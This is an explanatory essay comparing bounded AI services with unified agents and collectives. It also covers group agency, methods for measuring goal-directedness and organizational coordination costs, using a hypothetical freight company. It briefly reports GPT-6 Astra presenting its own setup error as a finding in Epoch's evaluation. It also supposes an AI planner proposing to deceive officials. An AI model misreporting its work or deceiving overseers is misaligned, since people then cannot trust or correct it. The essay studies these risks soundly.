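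Defenders of human control reply that checking can be quick. A driver can follow a navigation app almost all the time and still notice that a road is closed, and a manager could check an AI's plan in the same way. However, a manager who only checks plans is more like a board of directors than a chief executive. Gwern also warns that people check less as they come to trust a system, and may lose the skill to check it. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to use them will remain.

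Recent evidence shows people doing less of the work but still taking part in it. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR gave participants eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot covered a single task and measured how much human time a better model saves, not whether the model could have finished alone.

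Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Choosing actions can also make learning more efficient. For example, researchers who examine a medical trial's results as they arrive can sometimes stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. AI can similarly choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source.

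But a bounded service can make all these choices within its task. For example, a program can decide when to stop a trial without having goals beyond that trial. So this part of Gwern's case supports letting software choose its own steps more strongly than it supports giving software lasting goals.

### The service that combines the others

Even if tasks can be divided among services, something still has to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo argues that an orchestrator able to do this for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. Its developers might also have to train it over very long periods so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If it acquired goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. The freight company's orchestrator could therefore be dangerous even if the company set strict limits on its four services.

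Proponents of services answer that broad understanding doesn't require long-term goals, as Drexler's example of the translation program shows. Developers could also divide the overseer's work between services. One could take an hour to write a plan, and another could carry out the plan's next step. Each would have a bounded task, but together they could complete a project that lasted years.

Critics of this design worry that the plan itself could be unsafe. A planner asked to cure cancer might propose deceiving any officials who could stop its experiments. Defenders reply that a dangerous step in a written plan is easier to deal with than a hidden motive, because people can read the plan and reject it. But this only helps if somebody reads the plan, and a developer in a hurry might have the planner write directly for the second service, in a form that people can't follow.

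Ngo expected Drexler to say that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. He wrote that their real disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with one that developers had not divided into services.

### The 2019 predictions and the AI of 2026

Broad ability came first from language models that learned to predict text, which neither side foresaw. Ngo had thought it plausible that developers would train agents by letting them act in simulated worlds, much as people learn by acting in the real one. He was right that merging faculties would be efficient, since one model can now take on many new tasks from instructions alone. Drexler was also right that developers could separate a system's learning from its use.

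Companies now sell a single model for many kinds of work. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, for filling in forms, updating customer records, researching online, analysing scientific data and testing websites. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced one model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work. OpenAI divided its products by difficulty and price, whereas Drexler had expected specialized systems for specialized tasks.

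General models still have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indexes that the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A company could therefore gain by using different models for different work, although using two or three general models is very different from using thousands of narrow services.

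Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Mollick calls the model "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Epoch AI looked for such gaps by testing models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6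 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

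These results count against the idea that a single general model could already replace a skilled employee at Epoch. They don't show that a system of services would have done better, because the researchers tested each model alone. Epoch did remove one task, making basic charts, from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step and leaves the surrounding work to people. We would expect this kind of gradual division of work under Drexler's model, even though a general model does the automated part.

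### One model in many narrow roles

If the freight company's four services are one general model with different instructions, the company has both the shared faculties that Ngo expected and the separate, bounded tasks that Drexler wanted. Which side this supports depends on whether the dispute is about a unified *model* or a unified *agent*. The company has a unified model, but it has a unified agent only if something plans and acts towards goals across all four services.

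Turning a system of services into a unified agent might not take much work. The company could give one copy of the model all four sets of instructions, access to the bank account and a standing order to increase profits. This wouldn't require a new kind of AI, although the resulting agent might perform badly. If a service is narrow only because of its settings, a manager could remove that limit in an afternoon.

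### A collective of general agents

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo later described a case between a system of services and a unified agent, in which many AIs are each generally intelligent and work together as people do. Owners would have a strong incentive to copy a capable AI many times so that it could do more work. Ngo compares the resulting group to humanity, because chimpanzees lost control of their future to millions of people who had built up knowledge together, and no single person was intelligent enough to have taken control alone.

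Unlike Drexler's services, the members of such a collective are similar to one another, can change roles and might each have large-scale goals. The collective also differs from a single AI with many internal modules, which developers would train together for one objective, because its members would cooperate to suit their individual incentives.

If the freight company replaced its services with ten general agents, each agent could both plan routes and negotiate with warehouses. Removing one would slow the company down, but it could still do all the same tasks. In the original system, removing the route planner would leave the company unable to plan routes. The ten agents would not be an example of patchwork AGI, because each is already general.

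Ngo expects a single system to use its resources more efficiently than a collective, because training fits its modules closely together. By analogy, a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a collective could reorganize itself more easily, just as people find it easier to change how they run meetings than how their brains work.

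A collective may also be harder to correct. Suppose the ten freight agents learn from a shared score, and one tries a new way of scheduling deliveries. If this disrupts the others at first, the score falls, and the agent learns to abandon a method that might have worked once the others had adjusted. Ngo thinks a collective would probably be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single system, because its members' goals could conflict, but competition between them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. He doesn't conclude that either is safer in general, and expects the difference to depend mainly on how developers train the members.

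### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute depends on how far valuable work can be separated into parts. A unified agent has little to add if nearly everything the route planner needs from the document reader fits on a short form. But if the dispatcher has to ask the clerk, the manager and the customer about every difficult shipment, a single system that understands all of their concerns could do much better. Most businesses will have both kinds of work, so a unified agent might do better in customer relations while services continue to process invoices.

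The two sides also differ on how much time and computation it takes to make separate members work together, and how many errors result. Drexler expects AI to reduce all three. That would help services compete with a unified agent, but it would also help a collective of general agents, so easier coordination doesn't necessarily favour narrow components.

Drexler and Ngo also disagree about who will set long-term goals. Drexler acknowledges the danger from agents, and writes in a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". But he expects people to keep making strategic choices with advice from AI, while Ngo expects competition to take many of those choices away from them. At the freight company, the change Ngo expects might be hard to see. The software might at first suggest a quarterly target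 that the manager revises. A few years later, the manager might still sign every target but no longer know enough about the business to propose a different one.

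## When does a group count as a single agent?

If the freight company's manager just signs the targets the software proposes, it isn't clear whose targets they are, because no single service runs the whole business. One answer is that they belong to the company itself, as a group agent. A group agent is a group that forms and acts on its own goals and judgements coherently enough for us to treat it as one agent.

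### Beliefs, goals and actions

The best-known account of such groups is in the 2011 book *Group Agency*, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In their view, an agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs) and states that represent how it would like things to be (goals), and it can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, and hold that companies, trade unions, governments and churches can meet them. A state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, whatever its physical form. An entry in the routing program's database could be the freight company's belief that a motorway is closed, if the software and staff plan around it.

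Many groups fail these conditions. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) excludes pedestrians who happen to be on a street, and workers on strike, who coordinate their actions but remain separate agents. The members of a group agent may still disagree about its direction and even fight over it. For List, the question is whether we have to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

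List uses this point to argue that group agents are real and not just a figure of speech. Economists explain firms as maximizing profit, and political scientists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players. If our best theories have to include such goals, we have a provisional reason to believe in them, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they are essential to physical theory. Whether the goals are essential is open to doubt, at least for small groups. An assessor could probably trace every decision at the freight company to a particular message or setting, which would be hopeless at a company with 50,000 employees. Philosophers still dispute the idea of group agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts it with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals align their intentions,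 and asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist.

In 2021 List extended the theory to AI, arguing that agency can run on different kinds of hardware, which is biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organizations. A group agent is then a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people. The three conditions don't require the members to be human, so a mixture of employees and AI services could also meet them. List notes that a company's actions consist of what its members do, whereas the designers of an AI system only cause it to exist. Replacing the dispatcher with software would therefore change what the freight company consists of, without necessarily ending its agency.

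Whether a group counts as an agent affects who can be held responsible for what it does. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law did not hold any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, alongside the people who carried out, authorized or designed what it did. In a talk at the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop, David Storrs-Fox asked whether a group agent made up of people and AI could be blameworthy.

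### When consistent members form an inconsistent group

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose the freight company lets three of its services vote on new jobs, and takes a job only if a truck will be free (*p*) and the customer will pay (*q*).

| | A truck will be free (*p*) | The customer will pay (*q*) | Both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
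| Route planner | Yes | No | No |
| Document reader | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each service's own answers are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. A company that acted on all three majority answers might reserve a truck, approve the customer's credit and then turn the job down.

The company can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises, *p* and *q*, and working out the conclusion from the results. It then takes the job, although two of the three services would have refused it. If it instead votes only on the conclusion, it refuses the job but has no agreed reason to give the customer, because the route planner doubts the payment and the document reader doubts the truck.

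With a third premise, the group can disagree with all of its members. If the road must also be open, and each service votes against a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one. The company then takes a job that all three services would refuse.

Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining judgements on linked questions like these can always produce complete and consistent answers while accepting every consistent set of votes, counting all members equally and treating all questions alike. Voting on premises does not treat all questions alike, because it ignores votes on the conclusion.

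List concludes that the members' judgements together may determine the group's, even though the group's answer to a question doesn't depend only on the members' answers to that question. An assessor who asked each service separately whether to take the job would wrongly predict that the company would refuse. To predict correctly, the assessor also has to know how the routing program combines the answers. A programmer who changed which questions the services vote on could change which jobs the company takes without altering any of the services.

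### Predicting a system from its goals

A voting procedure gives the company judgements but not goals. One way to look for goals is to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, where we treat something as if it had beliefs and desires and see how well we can then predict it. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett calls anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system. A person qualifies, but a volcano doesn't, because physics predicts it better. Dennett thinks this predictability makes something an agent, while List takes it only as good evidence that the thing has beliefs and goals.

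To apply this test to the freight company, an assessor would need a record of its decisions and two sets of forecasts made in advance. One forecaster could assume the company wants full trucks, and the other could rely only on its written procedures. The company would pass if the forecasts based on the goal were clearly more accurate, or about as accurate with far less work.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. A device explanation is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent explanation is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let *D* be the average probability of the system's actions under the device explanations, and *A* the average under the agent explanations, both weighted towards more plausible explanations. If both kinds of explanation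 seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is *A*/(*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as likely. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so it didn't have to be efficient. When it followed the walls, it seemed to be avoiding them on purpose, but a simple rule explained the movement better.

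In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent explanation did much better than the device explanation if it allowed the goal to change, but worse if it assumed a single fixed goal. The freight company gets a new target every quarter, so an assessor who looked for one goal over the whole year could mistake the company for a device.

The calculation needs a full record of what the company could observe and what it did, but no experiments. The assessor also needs a list of possible goals and a way to work out the best action for each. That was easy on a grid with four balloons, but nobody can work out the best possible decision for a freight company. A different list of goals or different starting probabilities could also change the result.

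### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. Their model of a goal-seeker chooses better actions more often, and has an adjustable setting for how reliably it does so. This means that a clumsy system can still score above zero. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is the average of

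ln(probability the model gave to the option chosen) − ln(1/*n*),

using the setting that makes the average highest.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and smells which side the cheese is on. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. The freight company would also score 0.19 if it faced many choices between two trucks that differed only in how full they would be, and picked the fuller one 80% of the time.

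The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a large company could score higher than a small one just because it makes more choices. A company that always picked the emptier truck would score as high as one that always picked the fuller one, because both patterns are equally unlikely to arise by accident. Easy goals give low scores. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the score for the intended goal fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as success. If almost any way of running the freight company would keep its trucks 40% full, an assessor can infer little about what the company is trying to do from seeing it reach 40%.

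The score also depends on what the assessor measures. If the company is trying to drive a rival out of business but the assessor looks only at how full its trucks are, the score could be misleadingly low. If the assessor instead treats the company's own actions as its goal, the score could be misleadingly high, because any system that behaves predictably is perfectly directed towards doing what it does.

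MacDermott and colleagues' method requires trying out different behaviours in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. An assessor could do this for the routing program in a simulated freight market. Simulating the employees, the customers and their reactions to each other would be much harder, and the calculation might be too large to carry out. The published experiments used only small grids.

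### Changing what the system's actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would change their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

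In their own example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time, choosing left gives the 70% chance instead. If the mouse learns about the change and switches to left, it counts as an agent, because its choice depends on what the choice leads to.

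A further experiment can separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position is only a means to the cheese. An assessor could test in the same way whether the freight company values full trucks in themselves or only for the profit they bring.

The result can depend on whether the people who made the system are counted as part of it. If someone replaced a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before and make the room colder, so by this test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, the freight company's routing program might pass the test only when considered together with the engineers who update it.

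Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action. To use it, an assessor must be able to change the effects of each relevant action, let the system learn of the change and wait until its behaviour settles. Few companies would allow many experiments like this.

The procedure is also less reliable at counting agents than at detecting them. Some learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a system and one in a simpler model, and they accept both as accurate. They also report that the procedure wrongly counts a person and a robot as one agent when the two have exactly the same goal. If the freight company's dispatcher and quoting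 service both had filling trucks as their only goal, it could count them as one agent too. But List doesn't count strikers as a group agent, even though they share a goal.

### Testing the freight company

The causal test is still the most useful of these methods for an organization, because an assessor can run a rough version without knowing how to calculate the best decision. Suppose the manager wants trucks to be 85% full on average. The company normally meets this target through the quoting service, which offers discounts to customers who can wait until a truck has space.

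The assessor blocks the discounts for two months and makes sure that both the staff and the software have this information. If the trucks become emptier and stay that way, the company had a procedure for filling trucks but wasn't pursuing full trucks as a goal. If it is pursuing that goal, it will look for another way to fill them. The route planner might combine deliveries, the dispatcher might exchange loads with another firm, and the manager might rent smaller trucks. The trucks would become emptier at first and then fuller again.

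A recovery could have other causes, such as a busy season. If the company has several depots, the assessor could block the discounts at some of them and compare them with the rest. The assessor could also run a trial in which full trucks no longer count towards any target or bonus. If the depots in that trial look just as hard for new ways to fill trucks, they were probably doing it for some other reason, such as saving fuel.

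Even a genuine recovery doesn't show that the goal belongs to the company. The manager might personally care about full trucks and have told everyone else what to do. To check this, the assessor could wait until the manager leaves, or arrange a long absence, and see whether the company keeps pursuing the target under a replacement who hasn't heard of it. It might do so because the target appears in the quoting service's settings, the dispatcher's bonus and the monthly report to the owners. If so, the company holds the goal much as Hutchins's cockpit holds its landing speeds.

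But a target can also survive simply because nobody changes the quoting service's settings. The service will then go on offering discounts for years, whether or not anything in the company still aims at full trucks. The assessor should therefore block the discounts again after the change of staff. If the company finds another way to fill its trucks under the new manager, it has a goal that outlasts its members and guides what they do, which is much stronger evidence of group agency than either result alone.

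Who finds the new solution also matters. If the dispatcher works out the whole solution alone, the experiment may be evidence of the dispatcher's agency rather than the company's. The case for a group agent is stronger if several members contributed to the solution and none of them had the whole plan. Repeating the experiment with the employees limited to their written duties would show how much of the adaptation the software can manage, but that is a separate question, because a company can be a group agent even if people do all of its adapting.

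### Does agency depend on the observer?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their procedure finds an agent depends on which variables the assessor includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any test for agency depends on choices like this. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that judging each of these properties requires a choice that the facts alone don't settle. Together these choices form a reference frame.

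The most familiar of these choices is where to draw the system's boundary. If a person uses a stick to feel their way, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. We also have to decide which goals to take seriously, since we can describe anything as having a goal. For example, we could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Adaptation depends on what we count as a change. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if we count changes in its output as its input varies, but not if we count only changes to its rule.

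The finding that the freight company is an agent is therefore incomplete unless the assessor also states who was inside the boundary, which target the experiment concerned, and how much recovery counted as adaptation. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. If they are right, their argument applies to people and mice as much as to companies, so it gives no special reason to doubt that groups can be agents.

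Some answers are still better than others, even though they depend on a frame of reference. Speed also depends on a frame, but two people who agree on the frame can measure a truck's speed and find that one of them was wrong. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one possible criterion. A risk assessor could choose several reasonable frames before the experiment and report whether they all gave the same result.

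*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason it gives is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. The freight company's behaviour could likewise fit wanting to fill its trucks, save fuel or look efficient to its owners. However, an experiment can sometimes tell such goals apart. If fuel became free and the company still worked to fill its trucks, saving fuel could not be the whole explanation.

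Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about interacting agents is more serious for organizations. MacDermott and colleagues' score assumes that nothing outside the system reasons about what the system will do. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Similarly, the freight company might turn down a profitable job because it doesn't care about profit, or because it expects the customer to return with a better offer. Such situations can be modelled, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An assessor can still observe whether the company recovers when discounts are blocked, but may not be able to calculate a reliable score for it.

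### Are capable organizations coherent?

Large organizations may also lack stable goals. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behavior less well. To test it, he asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence or by coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) reports that the groups judging coherence tended to give lower rankings to whatever the other groups ranked as more intelligent. This held within every category, including organizations.

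The survey measured opinions, and people may find it harder to see the purpose behind a complex organization's behaviour. They may also hear more about the mistakes of powerful organizations than about those of small shops. The result is still a reason not to assume that an organization must be pursuing a single goal just because it is capable, but it doesn't show how coherent any particular organization is.

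Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, then measured incoherence in AI models directly. They divided a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. For numerical errors, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. If a load weighs 10 tonnes, a document reader that always reports 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A reader that reports 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first reader and 1 for the second.

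They gave several models released in 2025 science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the rise wasn't only because harder questions take longer. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest, where the results were noisy.

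Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some reason to expect erratic behaviour from an organization that gives long tasks to AI. But they tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, each working alone on tasks with well-defined objectives. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model improves. A freight company whose target rewards the wrong thing could likewise cause the same harm every time.

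In one experiment relevant to groups, they averaged several answers from the same model to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Suppose a single answer has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, so that its incoherence is 4/5, or 80%. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and the incoherence to 20%. A group can therefore be more coherent than its members, although the three services voting on a job were less coherent as a group. Averaging works for estimates, such as the time a trip will take. It can't help much once the company has sent a truck, because the company can't repeat that action and average the results.

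We also need to decide which of an organization's results should be consistent. The freight company might fill its trucks through discounts in spring, combined deliveries in summer and exchanges with another firm in autumn. An assessor who compared only its methods would think it incoherent, even if the trucks were 85% full all year. If the trucks were 50% full one month and 95% full the next under the same target, the target would be of little use for predicting what the company would do next.

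## What limits how far an organization can combine its members' abilities?

A freight company that keeps its trucks 85% full all year may still waste much of what its staff and software could do. The time and computation spent coordinating an organization's members, and the errors that result, make up its coordination cost. Economists and organization theorists studied this cost long before companies used AI, mostly to explain the size and structure of firms.

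### When firms replace markets

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist because coordinating specialists through market prices has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and long contracts are hard to write when the buyer doesn't yet know what they will need. Employment avoids much of this, because an employee agrees to follow directions "within certain limits" and the employer can decide the details later. The freight company, for example, pays a subcontracted driver for each trip. If it hired the driver instead, the contract would set the hours and pay, and the dispatcher could decide each morning where the driver goes.

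Organizing work inside a firm also has a cost, which is why one firm doesn't employ everybody. Coase thought this cost would rise as a firm took on more kinds of work in more places, and that the person running it would make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore tends to grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Suppose arranging a trip with a subcontractor costs the freight company €30 in calls and paperwork. Directing its first employed driver costs €10 a trip in the dispatcher's time, but each extra driver complicates the schedule, and by the tenth the cost reaches €30 a trip. The company would hire about ten drivers and subcontract the remaining trips.

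New technology can make firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge them by making distant work cheaper to direct, but added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it reduced the cost of using markets even more. AI could also do either. If software can compare fifty carriers and agree terms in seconds, the freight company might employ fewer drivers and still move more goods. An assessor who counted only the company's own staff and software could then conclude that the system was shrinking when it was growing.

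### Limited attention and separable parts

According to *Artificial Organisations* (2026), James March and Herbert Simon argued in 1958 that organizations divide large problems into parts that individuals can manage because people have bounded rationality. They have too little attention, memory and computing capacity to compare every option and foresee every consequence. Simon also thought that people often accept an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) contrasts this with economists' assumption that people look for the best option. When a strike closes the motorway, the dispatcher might phone warehouses until one has room, and never learn that another was cheaper.

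Dividing a problem helps only if the parts don't depend much on one another. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If some cubicles start hot and others cold, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but takes days to even out across the building. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected by the others only through their overall temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

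Simon thought the boundaries between departments work much like these walls, because employees deal mostly with a few close colleagues. If the freight company had a second depot in Lyon, the staff there could plan each day's deliveries without consulting Rotterdam. Over a quarter, the depots would affect each other, but mainly through totals such as the number of trucks each needed.

It is disputed whether people divide large jobs only because nobody can keep a whole job in mind. Simon thought human limits matter, since a person can hold only one conversation at a time and so can't work closely with many others. But he also argued that any complex system is easier to build from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of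 these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so an interruption undoes only a few steps of his work. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (Simon estimated 4,000, but he counted only the time for five parts per unit, even when Hora finished all ten.) A machine with a perfect memory would still benefit from finishing work in stable pieces if its steps sometimes failed.

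The organization theorist Jay Galbraith argued in the 1970s that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to process while they do it. Rules can cover expected events, and staff can refer exceptions to a manager, but in uncertain work there may be more exceptions than managers can handle. An organization can then reduce the need for communication by keeping spare capacity or making its units more self-contained. It can also handle more communication through better information systems or direct contact between departments.

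Suppose the freight company's dispatcher can resolve 20 exceptions a day and normally gets five. A port strike might bring 80. The company could keep spare trucks for such days, or let its depots settle problems directly with each other. An assessor who tested the company in a quiet week wouldn't learn whether it could cope with the strike, even if the dispatcher knew how to resolve each of the 80 exceptions.

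### How large should a team be?

A simple model shows how coordination cost can limit a team's size. Each of *n* members adds 10 units of output, and each pair of members costs *c* units to coordinate. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so net output is

10*n* − *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If *c* is 1, the tenth member adds 10 units, but coordinating with nine colleagues uses up 9 of them, so net output rises by only 1. The eleventh member adds nothing to net output. The best size is 10 or 11 members, with a net output of 55. With 21 members, coordination uses up everything the team produces. If *c* falls to 0.1, the best size is 100 or 101 members, with a net output of 505. The best team is about ten times as large and has about nine times the net output, although its members are no more capable.

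*Relationships Between Organization Size and Efficiency*, an early study in *Management Science*, modelled the paperwork that employees create for one another. In the model, total output had an upper bound that didn't depend on the number of employees. Efficiency generally rose at first as the organization grew, then fell in inverse proportion to its size.

In the pair model, efficiency never rises. A person working alone produces 10 units, but ten people together produce only 5.5 each. The model leaves out the benefit of specialization, which Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, include. They assume that making a product requires many different tasks, all of them necessary, and that a team divides these tasks equally. In a larger team, each person has fewer tasks and becomes better at them. Net output per member is

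*B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *B* is output per member before coordination costs, *H* is general knowledge and *C* is the coordination cost per member. The team should grow until one more member would raise *B* and *C* by the same amount.

For example, let *B* be 12√*n* and *C* be 2*n*. One person alone produces 10 units, each member of a group of nine produces 18, and a group of 36 produces nothing. If *C* halves to *n*, the best size rises from 9 to 36, and each member produces 36 units.

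Becker and Murphy use their model to explain why most paediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would then have to coordinate the child's care. Doctors do specialize in children's cancer and liver disease, which take much more knowledge to detect and treat. Historians could likewise become more expert by studying only a few years each, but they would constantly have to consult colleagues about the years before and after. They can reduce this need by choosing longer and more self-contained periods, much as most interactions in Simon's account happen within departments.

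### What a hierarchy saves and loses

An organization can avoid coordinating every pair by having everyone except the person at the top report to one superior. Then *n* members need only *n* − 1 links, and net output is 10*n* − *c*(*n* − 1). With *c* at 1, ten members in a hierarchy produce 91 units instead of 55. A hundred produce 901, whereas if all hundred coordinated with one another, coordination would use up 3,950 more units than they produced. As long as *c* is below 10, this formula sets no limit on the hierarchy's size.

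However, the formula assumes that nothing is lost as messages travel upwards. A superior with ten subordinates can't pass on everything they report and has to summarize it. If each summary keeps 80% of what the person at the top needs, only 51% remains after three summaries.

Summaries are especially likely to leave out facts that matter only in combination. Suppose five depots each receive an invoice with a new bank account number. Each supervisor treats this as a minor change and leaves it out of the weekly report, so nobody notices that all five numbers are the same. The depots' clerks might have discovered the fraud in an afternoon if they had talked to one another. A hierarchy therefore works best when the task is nearly decomposable, because people in different branches need to compare fewer details.

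In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in which workers try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which adds AI to this model, calls these people "solvers" and describes the arrangement as management by exception. Suppose the freight company's software handles 80% of shipments and the dispatcher needs 15 minutes for each of the others. In an eight-hour day the dispatcher can resolve 32 exceptions, enough for 160 shipments. If the software improves to 95%, the same dispatcher can cover 640.

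This works only if the software detects the problems it can't solve. If the quoting service accepts an impossible job without flagging it, the dispatcher may not find out until the customer complains.

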